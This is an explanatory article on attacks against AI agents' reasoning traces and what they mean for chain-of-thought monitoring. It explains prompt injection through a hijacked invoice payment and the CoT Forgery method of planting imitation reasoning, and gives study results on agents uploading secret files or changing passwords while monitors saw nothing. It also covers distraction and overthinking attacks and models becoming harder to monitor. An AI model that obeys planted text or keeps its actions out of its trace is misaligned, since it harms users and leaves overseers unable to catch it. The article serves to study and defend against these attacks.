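# Attacks on the reasoning traces of AI agents, and what they mean for oversight

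## What is a reasoning trace, and why do overseers read it?

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that an AI language model writes while it works on a task, before it answers or acts. Developers train reasoning models to write this text because it improves their results on mathematics, programming and other work that takes many steps. The trace also helps overseers, because a model often writes down that it is about to do something harmful, and a second program can read this and raise an alarm before the model acts. Developers now rely on this kind of monitoring for AI agents, the systems that browse, send e-mail and spend money on a user's behalf. But agents also read web pages, messages and files written by strangers, and what an agent reads can affect what it writes next, so a stranger can influence the trace that overseers depend on.

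### From question to answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. If the model can't write out intermediate steps, it has to get a hard problem right in a single pass. *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who use its Claude models, describes how Claude works through a problem in writing before it answers. Claude restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops approaches that fail, then draws on all that text when it writes its answer. OpenAI's comparable guide, *Reasoning models*, says this reasoning can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands.

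A trace can contain things, such as an intention to cheat, that training would have pushed out of the final answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers from AI companies, safety organisations and universities, attributes this to how these models are trained. In reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for a good final answer and largely leave the text before it ungraded. Training therefore favours reasoning that helps the model reach a good answer, even if that reasoning would look unacceptable to a reader.

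### The agent loop

An agent is a model that works in steps with tools. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes each step. The model receives its context, which consists of the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and the record of earlier tool calls and their results. It writes a stretch of reasoning, then either calls a tool or replies to the user. If it calls a tool, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result (the tool output) to the context, and the next step begins. Anthropic treats the whole loop as a single turn, with new reasoning between tool calls. A web page that the agent fetched in its third step is still in the context when the model reasons in its fourth.

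All of this reaches the model as one continuous stream of text, which role tags divide into parts. A role tag is a marker for where a piece of text comes from. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, set out how a model should treat the text under each tag:

| Role | Text under the tag | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| System | The developer's standing instructions | Outranks the user |
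| User | The user's messages | External and possibly hostile, but needs a response |
| Reasoning | The model's own working | Trust it and act on its conclusions |
| Assistant | The model's own replies | Trust it and continue |
| Tool | Web pages, files and other outside data | Use it as information, never obey it |

The tags are only labels within the text. Whether a model treats a line in a file as information or as an order depends on what it has learned. Models are prone to role confusion, which means they treat text as coming from the source it sounds like, regardless of its tag.

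### An invoice with an extra line

Prompt injection takes advantage of this. It is an instruction that someone with no authority over the agent plants in text the agent will read. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides simulated workplaces, including a bank, for testing agents against it. In one of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored as a file. One of the attacker's goals in the same simulated bank is to have money sent to the attacker's own account. Suppose the attacker has added a sentence to the bill that orders a transfer to that account.

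1. The agent reads the request, writes that it needs the amount and the payee's account number, and calls the tool that opens the file.
2. The tool returns the invoice. The planted sentence arrives with it, under the same tool tag as the amount due.
3. The agent reasons again. It may write that the sentence came from the file and that the user never asked for a second payment. Or it may treat the sentence as part of the job and write that two payments are due.
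4. The agent calls the payment tool, once or twice, and tells the user that it has paid the bill.

Debenedetti and colleagues then check the simulated bank's records to see whether the attacker got the money. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker achieved their goal.

### What a monitor sees

The user in this example sees only a reassuring message, but a monitor has access to more. A monitor is a program, now usually another AI model, that follows an agent's work and flags trouble. It may review the agent's actions, its reasoning or both, and the aim is to block an action before it does harm, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). Such monitors are now the main form of oversight for the agents that AI companies use internally (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026,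 *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*).

A monitor that reads only actions sees the agent open an invoice and make two payments. This may not look odd, since some bills require two payments and the second account number is in the file. A monitor that also reads the reasoning may find the agent's explanation that it is making the second transfer because of an instruction in the invoice. The monitor can then hold the payment and ask the user.

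Two numbers describe how well a monitor does this: recall, the share of bad runs it flags, and the false alarm rate, the share of good runs it flags by mistake. Neither is very informative without the other. If a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate checks 10,000 bills, ten of which lead to a hijacked payment, it catches nine of the hijacks but also stops about a hundred honest payments, so more than nine in ten alarms are false. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much disruption each alarm causes. Korbak and colleagues point out that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful when the agent can easily try again.

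### Who gets to read the trace

Most customers of the large AI companies cannot read a model's raw reasoning. Anthropic returns only a summary written by a different model, and for many of its models it returns no text at all unless the customer asks. No setting makes the raw trace available. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and offers an optional summary. Whether Google shows the reasoning depends on how the customer accesses the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys what vendors make visible and lists a Google console that shows the model's thinking next to its response, but Jia and colleagues could not get reasoning text from Gemini 2.5 Flash through a programming interface.

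Anthropic was once more open and made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thought process visible. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) gives two reasons why companies withhold raw traces. Competitors could train their own models on them, and traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Several developers have, however, shared raw traces under agreed terms with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights, such as Alibaba's Qwen3, can also read everything it writes.

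The company that built the bill-paying assistant on a commercial model therefore probably monitors a summary of the reasoning trace, while the model's developer keeps the raw text. Anthropic states that its summaries keep the key ideas, but a passing remark about an odd line in an invoice may not count as a key idea.

### The case for monitoring reasoning

When Korbak and colleagues published their position paper in July 2025, they gave two grounds for expecting a trace to reveal misbehaviour.

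One reason overseers read reasoning traces is that models have to write out their steps when the reasoning is long enough. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves up the stack, and a result at the top can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it out as a token and reads it in again. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to run through the text, which works as the model's memory. People can normally understand that text, since models first learn to write from human language. But Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the written part of the reasoning could look harmless while the incriminating part stays inside the model.

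The other ground is propensity. Models often write out their reasoning even when the task does not require it. The position paper gives an example of a statement found in traces that fits the invoice almost exactly: "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Korbak and colleagues consider propensity less robust than necessity, and they could not tell how much each has contributed to the success of monitoring so far.

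When agents follow a planted instruction, they write out their reasoning mostly from habit, since an action such as a second bank transfer doesn't take elaborate planning. Jia and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small model, continue banking tasks with its reasoning switched off, starting just after it had read a planted instruction. It carried out the instruction, at least in part, in 60% of the runs. An agent that can obey without writing anything doesn't have to reveal that it is obeying. The argument that agents need to write out their reasoning would be stronger for an attack that made them search through many files and combine what they found.

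Korbak and colleagues also warned that the opportunity was fragile, for reasons that lie mostly in ordinary development decisions:

- More reinforcement learning could let the text drift away from readable English.
- Developers who grade the reasoning itself, for length or style or inoffensive content, may get reasoning that reflects the model's decisions less well.
- Grading only the answers can have a milder version of the same effect, because the same network writes both.
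- New architectures could carry out long reasoning in internal states, with no text at all.

They added that a future model might deliberately hide its reasoning once it knew about the monitor. They also did not accept a clean trace as strong evidence of safety when a task does not require written reasoning.

Some of this has begun to happen. In January 2026 the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, still described reasoning monitoring as a significant but fragile opportunity. By September OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than its earlier models, and Google DeepMind has called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though still legible. Davies and Bearman collect both statements. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, has proposed independently verified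 reports on how much step-by-step computation companies' models can do without writing it in their reasoning traces. In December Taylor and colleagues tested new models and found that many of the properties that support monitorability were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness and monitorability are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how far the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer or action. Monitorability is broader and more practical, and UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. METR (2026) treats written reasoning as one thing that may improve monitorability, by making cheating or hidden goals easier to detect.

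A trace can be useful to a monitor even when it isn't fully faithful. Suppose the bill-paying agent writes that the invoice lists a second transfer and that it will make both. This doesn't explain why the model treated a line in a file as an order. Perhaps the model did so because the line was phrased like a user's request. The trace still gives a monitor all the information it needs to stop the second transfer.

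A trace could also track the model's computation closely but in a shorthand that nobody can follow, which is why Davies and Bearman list readability as a separate condition from faithfulness. They mention that an OpenAI report on misaligned agents printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' original reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original.

### Two adversaries

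Korbak and colleagues note that most of the risk may lie in cases where "a human attacker or a misaligned agent" is trying to evade the monitor. These two adversaries pose different problems.

The human attacker is an outsider who controls some of what the agent reads, such as one sentence of an invoice. The outsider cannot write in the trace directly and can only influence it through the model's response to the planted text. The agent itself may have no bad aims. If it takes the second payment for part of its job, it has no reason to hide the payment and may record it openly. A misaligned agent has aims that its developers would reject, and because it writes the trace itself, it can try to keep those aims out. Prompt injection requires only the outsider. Research on concealment is still relevant to it, because such research measures how much a model can leave unwritten, and an omission hides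 information from the monitor no matter who benefits.

The most straightforward way for the outsider to attack the trace is to redirect it. In one banking run that Jia and colleagues examined, the agent mistook a planted instruction for a note from the user. Its reasoning went back and forth between that instruction and the real task, and a scheduled payment ended up going to the attacker's account. A reader could follow all of this reasoning. The outsider can also plant text that resembles the model's own reasoning, so that the model continues from conclusions it never reached, or plant material that makes the reasoning long or muddled without giving the model any instructions.

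The hardest case for a monitor is an input that changes the agent's action but leaves no sign in the trace. Jia and colleagues found an example in another banking run, where the planted instruction was to change the account password. In the first half of its reasoning, the agent looked for last month's bill and concluded that the user's message was unclear and might be a test. It didn't mention a password or the planted text. It then changed the password, and did the same in all four reruns from that halfway point. All six monitors that read this half of the reasoning rated the risk near zero.

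## How can text planted by an outsider pass for the agent's own reasoning?

An agent's context contains both its own earlier reasoning and the web pages it has fetched, with only role tags to tell them apart. A person hears other people's remarks but not their own thoughts, whereas a model receives both kinds of text through the same channel. If the model recognizes its own reasoning by some feature other than the tags, an outsider who can copy that feature can plant text that the model takes for its own reasoning, without any access to the trace.

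Ye and colleagues found that the models they tested go mainly by style, so role confusion extends even to a model's own reasoning.

### Why a model trusts its reasoning

Role tags began as a formatting trick, according to the write-up Ye and colleagues published with their paper. In 2020, GPT-3 users typed labels for "user" and "assistant" into their prompts so that the model would continue the text as a dialogue and answer the question. Without the labels, it might just add more questions. ChatGPT turned these labels into tags that the provider's software inserts, and developers later added separate tags for tool output and reasoning. Customers of a commercial model normally can't insert a real tag, because the software breaks any tag they type into ordinary characters, but anyone can copy the writing style of the text that normally appears inside one.

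Attackers benefit from imitating a model's reasoning because the model has to rely on it. If a model worked out every conclusion again before using it, its earlier reasoning would be useless. Models learn to check users' requests against their rules because users can be hostile, but a conclusion in the reasoning looks as if it has already passed that check.

A model can resist a planted instruction by noticing that it came from a web page and therefore has no authority. This defence works however the attacker phrases the instruction. A model may instead recognise that the instruction resembles attacks from its training, but that stops working once an attacker finds a new phrasing. Ye and colleagues suspected that models relied on this kind of recognition, because human testers had reached success rates near 100% against models with almost perfect scores on fixed benchmarks. To test this,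 they needed an attack that was new to the models and that would work only if a model mistook where the text came from.

### What imitated reasoning did

An attack called CoT Forgery plants text that resembles the target model's reasoning and concludes that the request is acceptable. It was developed in late 2025 for an OpenAI red-teaming contest, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, and it won. Each attempt was a single message or web page, with no second try and no access to the model's internals.

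In the agent test, the agent had access to a command line and a local file of secrets, and its task was to summarise a web page. Some pages contained an ordinary injection, which was a fake user command to upload the file to an outside server. Others contained the same command plus imitated reasoning that justified it. The ordinary injection succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with downloadable weights, where it succeeded in 26%. Adding the imitated reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% on every model.

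Ye and colleagues also tried the attack in plain chat, with 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test of whether models refuse. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of the requests when these came alone or with older kinds of attack. Imitated reasoning raised compliance to more than 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and to between 17% and 52% for the three sizes of GPT-5. The attacker in these tests is the user, so they are weaker evidence about outsiders than the agent test. But they make it easier to study why the attack works, because the context contains nothing else.

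In one variation, Ye and colleagues replaced plausible justifications with absurd ones based on an irrelevant detail, such as what the user was wearing. The absurd versions succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for the plausible ones. If the model had been evaluating the text as an outsider's argument, the absurd versions should have succeeded much less often.

In another variation, a second model rephrased each planted passage to make the same argument without the vocabulary and sentence patterns typical of the target's reasoning. A human reader would hardly notice the difference, but average success fell from 61% to 10%. Replacing just one two-word phrase that is common in these models' traces lowered average success by 19%.

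All six targets were OpenAI models, which probably helped the attack. OpenAI's models at the time reasoned in a terse, very recognisable style and often discussed safety rules, which Ye and colleagues attribute to their training. A model with a less distinctive style might be harder to imitate. However, OpenAI's policy of withholding raw traces did not protect o4-mini. An attacker may not need to see a particular model's trace if a related model with downloadable weights reasons similarly.

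### How role probes work

These tests show what the models did, but not how they classified the planted text. To investigate this, Ye and colleagues examined the models' activations, the lists of numbers a model computes for each token at each layer. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to identify a token's role from those numbers.

Ordinary conversations would have made bad training data. In a real conversation, text under the reasoning tag also sounds like reasoning, so a probe could learn the style and never learn the tag. The method avoids this by keeping the text constant:

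1. Take passages of ordinary web text that belong to no role, 1,250 of them for each model.
2. Make five copies of each passage and put each copy under a different tag: system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool.
3. Run the copies through the model and record the activations for every token of the passage, leaving out the tags themselves.
4. Train a linear classifier to predict from a token's activations which tag its copy was under.

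Since the words in the five copies are identical, the classifier can use only the changes that the tags make inside the model. It computes one weighted sum of the activations per role and turns the five sums into probabilities. If $h_t$ stands for the activations of token $t$, and $w_r$ and $b_r$ for the weights and offset that the classifier has learned for role $r$, then

$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{e^{\,w_r \cdot h_t + b_r}}{\sum_{r'} e^{\,w_{r'} \cdot h_t + b_{r'}}}$$

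A token's "CoTness" is the probability the classifier assigns to the reasoning role, and its "Userness" is the probability it assigns to the user role. A CoTness of 80% means that, by the classifier's estimate, the token's activations closely resemble those of text under a reasoning tag.

Ye and colleagues first applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. Under the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, while the user's messages averaged 3% and the replies 5%. So the probes worked on real dialogue, although they weren't trained on any. When the researchers removed every tag, the same reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation under user tags, which marked all of it as the user's words, the reasoning scored 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness.

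A probe that had learned only the effect of tags was therefore responding to style. This suggests that the model uses the same internal feature for "this has a reasoning tag" and "this sounds like reasoning", and that style has the stronger effect when the two conflict.

User text behaves similarly, which matters more for ordinary injections. In 200 real conversations, Ye and colleagues moved the users' messages under tool tags, where an agent would find a planted command. Across four models, the messages kept a Userness of 76–88% and never scored above 20% for the tool role. Position also matters, because text registers less as system text the later it appears in the context, and inserting system tags made no difference. This may explain an older finding that long system prompts lose some of their authority over a model.

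### What the probes found in attacks

When Ye and colleagues ran the probes on the StrongREJECT attacks, the imitated reasoning averaged 79% CoTness and the model's genuine reasoning averaged 68%. The imitation scored higher probably because it contains more phrases typical of reasoning than a model uses when it is working on something. The rephrased passages averaged only 29%, and the probes mostly identified them, correctly, as user text.

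The score also predicted whether an attack would work. The researchers grouped 626 attempts by the CoTness of the planted text. There were two attempts for each of the 313 requests, one in the original style and one rephrased. The success rate was 9% in the lowest-scoring group and 90% in the highest. The probe measures CoTness from the input alone, before the model writes anything.

For ordinary injections against agents, the researchers needed another way to vary the Userness score, because users have no single style to add or remove. Stating where the text came from was enough. They wrote 212 short frames to put around one fixed command to upload a file, some labelling the command as the user's and others giving it a different source. Only 24% of the frames attributed the command to the user, but those frames accounted for all of the top 5% of Userness scores. The model had treated an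 attacker's label, typed as ordinary text in a web page, as evidence of who was speaking.

Over 1,000 attempts with these frames, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Userness also predicted success within the subset of frames that claimed to come from the user.

### Misperception or obedience?

A model that uploads a file because a web page told it to might have mistaken the command for the user's, or it might have correctly identified the page as the source and obeyed anyway. In the second case, the model needs to learn which sources outrank others, but that wouldn't help a model that gets the source wrong.

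The behavioural evidence favours the view that models mistake planted text for their own reasoning, at least when the text imitates that reasoning. A model that knowingly obeyed outside text should also have obeyed the rephrased version, which made the same request on the same grounds. Warnings don't help much. When a system prompt told the models to look out for faked reasoning, the attack's success rate on another set of harmful requests fell from 97% to 92% on gpt-oss-120b and from 88% to 83% on o4-mini, and stayed at 96% on gpt-oss-20b. The models often mentioned the warning in their traces but then failed to apply it to the planted passage.

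A rival explanation is that style acts directly on the model's willingness to comply. A model that has seen many stretches of safety reasoning end in permission, each followed by a helpful answer, might have learned to continue that pattern. The style would then raise the probe's score as a side effect, and the score would predict success without contributing to it. Owain Mogford, who attacks AI systems professionally to test them, compares the score to a thermometer, which shows that someone is ill but can't cure them by being cooled.

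Mogford repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b with 16 harmful requests and one consumer graphics card, and got results in the same direction. He then tried to test which of the two explanations was right by changing the model's activations while leaving the text alone. Pushing the activations along the probe's reasoning direction barely affected how often attacks succeeded. As a control, he pushed them in a direction chosen to separate compliance from refusal, and that barely affected the success rate either. The method was therefore too weak for the first result to count as evidence for the rival explanation.

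Mogford also transplanted the activations from a rephrased passage into a run with the original. The attack's success rate dropped from 75% to 25%, but a random disturbance of the same size lowered it just as much. He concluded that the question was unresolved. Two of his observations give some support to the rival explanation. About 95% of the internal difference between original and rephrased passages lay outside the directions that the probe uses, and among passages in the same style, the score no longer predicted which attacks would work.

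Charles Ye, the paper's lead author, replied in comments under the name charlescye. He agreed that the probe measures role perception from downstream and does not identify its cause. He argued that the causal claim rests on the design of the agent experiment, which borrows the idea of an instrumental variable from economics. The experiment keeps the command fixed and changes only the label around it, and Userness and success rise together. Success can't have caused Userness, because Userness is measured first. A hidden third factor would have to respond to both real role tags and false labels and also drive compliance, and Ye thinks that anything with those properties would be role perception or a component of it.

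This is a good argument, but it assumes that a label affects compliance only through perceived role. A label can also make a command stand out from the page around it, and user messages tend to be prominent too. Steering experiments on gpt-oss-20b in July 2026 have since strengthened the argument. Researchers computed the average difference in activations between a command with a user label and the same command with a tool label, then added that difference to the activations of the tool-labelled command. The command's success rate rose from almost zero to nearly 80%, although its text did not change. Shifting the activations of a user-labelled command in the opposite direction brought its success rate close to zero. The samples were small, with about 50 runs at each steering strength, but the experiments provide the direct test that was missing for ordinary injections.

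No such test exists for imitated reasoning. Ye concedes that the evidence there is weaker, because rephrasing a passage changes many things at once. The experiments firmly establish that writing planted text in the style of reasoning gives it more authority than its content warrants. The best available explanation is that the model literally takes the text for its own thought, but this has not been proven.

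The probes also work only on some models. Reading activations requires the model's weights, so Ye and colleagues could probe only open models. They chose four with between 20 and 120 billion parameters: the two gpt-oss models, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. For o4-mini and GPT-5, the only evidence is their behaviour. Even with the weights, a linear probe works only if the model separates roles in a simple geometric way. Every model they tested cleanly separated user text from assistant text, but fewer cleanly separated reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b, the subject of the gardening example, was especially easy to probe. The CoTness results should therefore carry over to other models less reliably than the Userness results.

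### How newer models fare

The models in these experiments date from 2025, and developers have since trained their successors against such attacks. To help with this, OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and tested it on an internal copy of the attack arena from a large public competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. An early version of GPT-Red also found attacks that imitate the model's reasoning. The Hacker News (2026) reports that these "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came directly from the user, so they correspond to the chat experiments and not to the poisoned web page.

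GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is better still at resisting injections in general. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks in the company's automated tests, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. But the tests use GPT-Red, which OpenAI also trains its models against, so the results may overstate Astra's resistance.

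An outside test by Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack competitions, had less reassuring results. It tested agents that wrote code, used tools or operated a computer against 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 contests. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A real attacker could make many more attempts, because putting up web pages costs almost nothing.

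Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. The Decoder reports an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. In a separate browser test, 3.7% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded without added safeguards, and none succeeded when additional software scanned incoming data and blocked dangerous actions.

These figures don't show how the newer models resist. The models may have learned to perceive roles correctly, or only to recognise more attacks, including imitated reasoning. Ye and colleagues believe the second explanation. They acknowledge in their write-up that the leading closed models now mostly withstand CoT Forgery, but they say the models seem to do so by doubting their own reasoning, for example by remarking that a passage doesn't sound like their thinking.

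If that is right, the defence could weaken oversight, because a model that discounts a passage for sounding wrong may also discount one it wrote itself, and then its actions no longer follow from its trace. charlescye suspects that heavy adversarial training has this effect. He bases this on an informal impression that models good at noticing tampering with their earlier output are also good at resisting injections. Nobody has yet shown that a model trained this way acts against its own reasoning more often. OpenAI reports that Astra is both more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol and harder to monitor, but many things changed between the two models, and the report does not link these two changes.

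### What reaches the monitor

In the bill-paying example, the invoice could contain a passage, written in the style of the agent's reasoning, which concludes that the user has already approved a second transfer. If the agent mistakes this passage for its own reasoning, it has no reason to mention the invoice. It can write that, since the second transfer is approved, it will now make both payments.

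An agent that follows an ordinary injection may name the source website or file in its trace. Injected text that imitates the agent's reasoning can remove this clue, because the outsider's argument then appears in the trace as the agent's own view, in its usual style and without a source. A monitor that reads only the trace sees a calm, coherent account that makes a payment look legitimate. A company that sees only a summary of the trace is even less likely to notice the attack.

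The attack's success rate doesn't measure how often planted text passes for the agent's own reasoning. The 56–70% in the agent test counts uploads of the file, and an agent could upload the file after writing almost anything. It could also mention the planted passage and still act on it.

A monitor that has the tool output as well as the trace can find where the claim that the user approved the payment first appeared, in the invoice, and check that the user never said it. But the source isn't always an outsider. Ye and colleagues point to cases in which Claude wrote something that sounded like a user's command in its own reply and later treated it as a real instruction. An agent with that fault can produce its own permission for a payment, and a monitor that searched only the invoice for the approval would miss it.

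## Can an input spoil the reasoning without giving any order?

The planted texts described so far either contained instructions for the agent or imitated its reasoning. Text that does neither can also change what a model writes, because the model works from everything in its context and has to decide which parts matter. This interference is hard for a monitor to detect, since the trace may contain no planted instruction and the agent has no bad intention to reveal.

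### Distracting remarks

The best-known early example is CatAttack (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025, *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*), an automated search for sentences that make a model fail at mathematics problems without changing the problems. Reasoning models are slow and expensive to attack, so the researchers searched with a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, and then tried the successful versions on DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length. Of 1,618 problems that V3 could normally solve, the search found a misleading version of 574, and 114 of those also made R1 fail. When people checked these versions, only about 60% still had the same meaning.

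The researchers then picked three additions that could follow any problem: general advice about saving money, a remark about cats, and a question that hinted at a wrong number. They tested them on 225 problems from nine collections. R1 normally got 1.5% of the problems wrong, or roughly three. With the additions, it got 4.5% wrong, or roughly ten, but a problem counted as failed if any of the three additions misled the model, so the attack had three chances at each. The hint alone doubled R1's error rate. The remark about cats left it unchanged, although according to the paper's abstract that remark more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

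In one example the correct answer was 171.43 and the hint in the planted question was about 175, but the model answered 160, so copying the hint doesn't fully explain the errors. Rajeev and colleagues don't explain what went wrong inside the model. A later study, *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), offers a partial explanation. It found that models gave distracting text a disproportionate share of attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one, especially when they answered wrongly. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that a model treats irrelevant material as part of the problem.

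CatAttack is now mainly of historical interest, since its targets are old and attackers are unlikely to target mathematics problems. Lee and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, including customer-service jobs that require tools. They added a random document, a random chat history or a "hard negative", text written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell by 9% with random documents and by 38% with hard negatives. Hard negatives lowered its score from 74.8% to 25.2% on retail customer-service tasks, but only from 87.7% to 83.2% on competition mathematics.

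Giving a model a search tool and a calculator improved its results on clean inputs, but when distractors were present, the resulting agent did worse than the same model without tools. Lee and colleagues think that agents trust what their tools return and carry mistaken ideas from one step into the next.

Long documents can hide distractions, but shortening an agent's context to remove them can make its performance decline faster as tasks get longer. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), padding the context lowered an agent's success rate, but with or without padding, the odds of success fell by roughly a third each time the number of steps doubled. When the context was compressed instead, the odds halved with each doubling. An agent that discards text to get rid of junk may also discard something it needs later.

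A monitor that checks the agent's work has a fair chance of spotting a calculation that has gone wrong, because the wrong step is often in the trace. If it looks only for signs of deception or harmful intent, it will find none, because the agent is honestly trying to solve the problem. The document that distracted the agent may also distract the monitor if the monitor reads it.

### Puzzles that use up reasoning

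An attacker may also want to make the reasoning longer, whatever the answer. In *OVERTHINK*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted puzzles in web pages and other documents that a model consults to answer a user's question. The model works on the puzzle in its trace and then answers the question as usual, so the user notices only a delay.

The hardest puzzles are not the best at prolonging a model's reasoning. Three reasoning models generated an average of about 21,000 tokens on a Sudoku but only about 8,900 on a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a Sudoku takes longer because it has many small steps that the model can check, and each failed check makes it try something else. If a problem is too hard for the model to check its own progress, the model has less to explore.

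In the main test, the researchers added the same kind of planted text to 350 questions from three collections and compared nine models with and without it. The table gives results for four of the models on FreshQA, which pairs questions with long web pages, and SQuAD, which uses short passages.

| Model | FreshQA: reasoning tokens | FreshQA: accuracy | SQuAD: reasoning tokens | SQuAD: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
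| o1 | 570 → 7,150 | 91% → 95% | 160 → 7,440 | 100% → 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 550 → 3,190 | 89% → 87% | 220 → 4,450 | 100% → 100% |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 | 84% → 80% | 150 → 2,940 | 100% → 99% |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 | 78% → 83% | 140 → 2,870 | 97% → 98% |

OverThink does contain a kind of order, since the planted text includes a request to solve the puzzle and a reason to keep the solution out of the answer. When the researchers planted a puzzle more simply, o1 still reasoned for more than six times as long, but its accuracy fell to 40% and traces of the puzzle appeared in its answers. The request therefore does much to hide the attack.

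Other studies show that a request isn't always necessary. The CatAttack additions made R1's responses at least one and a half times as long in 28% of cases. *Inducing Overthink*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, starts by observing that models reason at excessive length when a problem is incomplete or contradicts itself. An invoice whose figures don't add up might have the same effect on the bill-paying agent, whether the supplier made a mistake or someone altered them.

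An agent can keep doing extra reasoning after the step in which it reads the planted text. In *OTora*, Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that shopped, handled e-mail or operated a computer. After opening a page with planted material, the agents used up to ten times as many reasoning tokens, with almost no loss of accuracy on their tasks. This is another mixed case, because part of the material was a standing instruction about how to reason. The instruction stayed in the context, so it kept affecting later steps.

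### What a long trace costs a monitor

Kumar and colleagues did not test a monitor, but their token counts give an idea of how much more text one would have to read. GPT-5's trace on a FreshQA question grew from about 560 tokens to 3,610, so a monitor that reads only the trace would have more than six times as much text. A monitor that also reads the web page would go from about 8,100 tokens to 11,500, an increase of 43%, because the page was already much longer than the trace. With the short SQuAD passages, a monitor that reads both the passage and the trace would have eleven times as much text.

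Providers charge less for the tokens a model reads than for those it writes, so cost alone may not persuade a company to give up monitoring. A more serious problem is that relevant lines are harder to find in a long trace. A 30-token sentence mentioning a second payment makes up about 5% of a 560-token trace, but less than 1% of a 3,610-token trace. If the monitor reads only a sample of the long trace, it may miss that sentence.

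The attack is also easy to recognise from the trace's length, since a simple question is followed by thousands of tokens about a Sudoku, so Kumar and colleagues propose monitoring the trace as a defence. In one run, the model's output included a remark that the request looked like an attempt to get it to do something unusual. However, three commercial or open-source filters for prompt injection did not flag the planted text. Customers who can't read the raw trace still pay for its tokens, so they can notice when an easy job becomes expensive.

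A strict limit on reasoning length would also stop some legitimate work, because difficult tasks need long reasoning. *OTora* found that such limits did not fully stop attacks that added only a little reasoning at a time. Attackers may also target the monitor. *From Shield to Target* (2026) examines slowdown attacks on the AI guardrails that monitor agents.

### Errors placed in a half-written trace

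An outsider can't edit an agent's trace, but researchers can edit the traces of models they run themselves. They also do this to test faithfulness, but here the edits help show how well a model recovers once something wrong has entered its reasoning.

In the first tests, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave models a problem and started their reasoning for them with text that rambled, dealt with another question or contained mistakes (*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*). Large models were almost always right when asked whether a passage was relevant. But when the same passage opened their own reasoning, they tended to carry on with it, and accuracy fell by as much as 92%. With short irrelevant openings, the largest DeepSeek model tested did worse than the smallest.

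von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, got much better results by interrupting reasoning that was already under way:

1. They collected 600 mathematics problems that all nine of their open models could solve, along with 231 science and 326 logic problems, and kept each model's own correct trace.
2. They cut each trace at one of five points, between 10% and 90% of the way through.
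3. They made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, an unrelated encyclopaedia paragraph or the start of reasoning about another topic. One of the harmless changes was to paraphrase the reasoning so far.
4. They let the same model continue eight times, and counted it as robust if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

Most models were robust in nearly every case. The two studies' results differ partly because the damage occurred in different places. Yang and colleagues put the bad text at the very beginning, so the model had no reasoning about the real problem to return to. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) compared positions and found the start was worst for all five of its small models. R1-Llama-8B, for example, recovered 65.5% of the time when the distraction came at the start and 81.5% to 93% of the time when it came later. The choice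 of problems also helped the models in von Recum and colleagues' study, which used only problems they could already solve.

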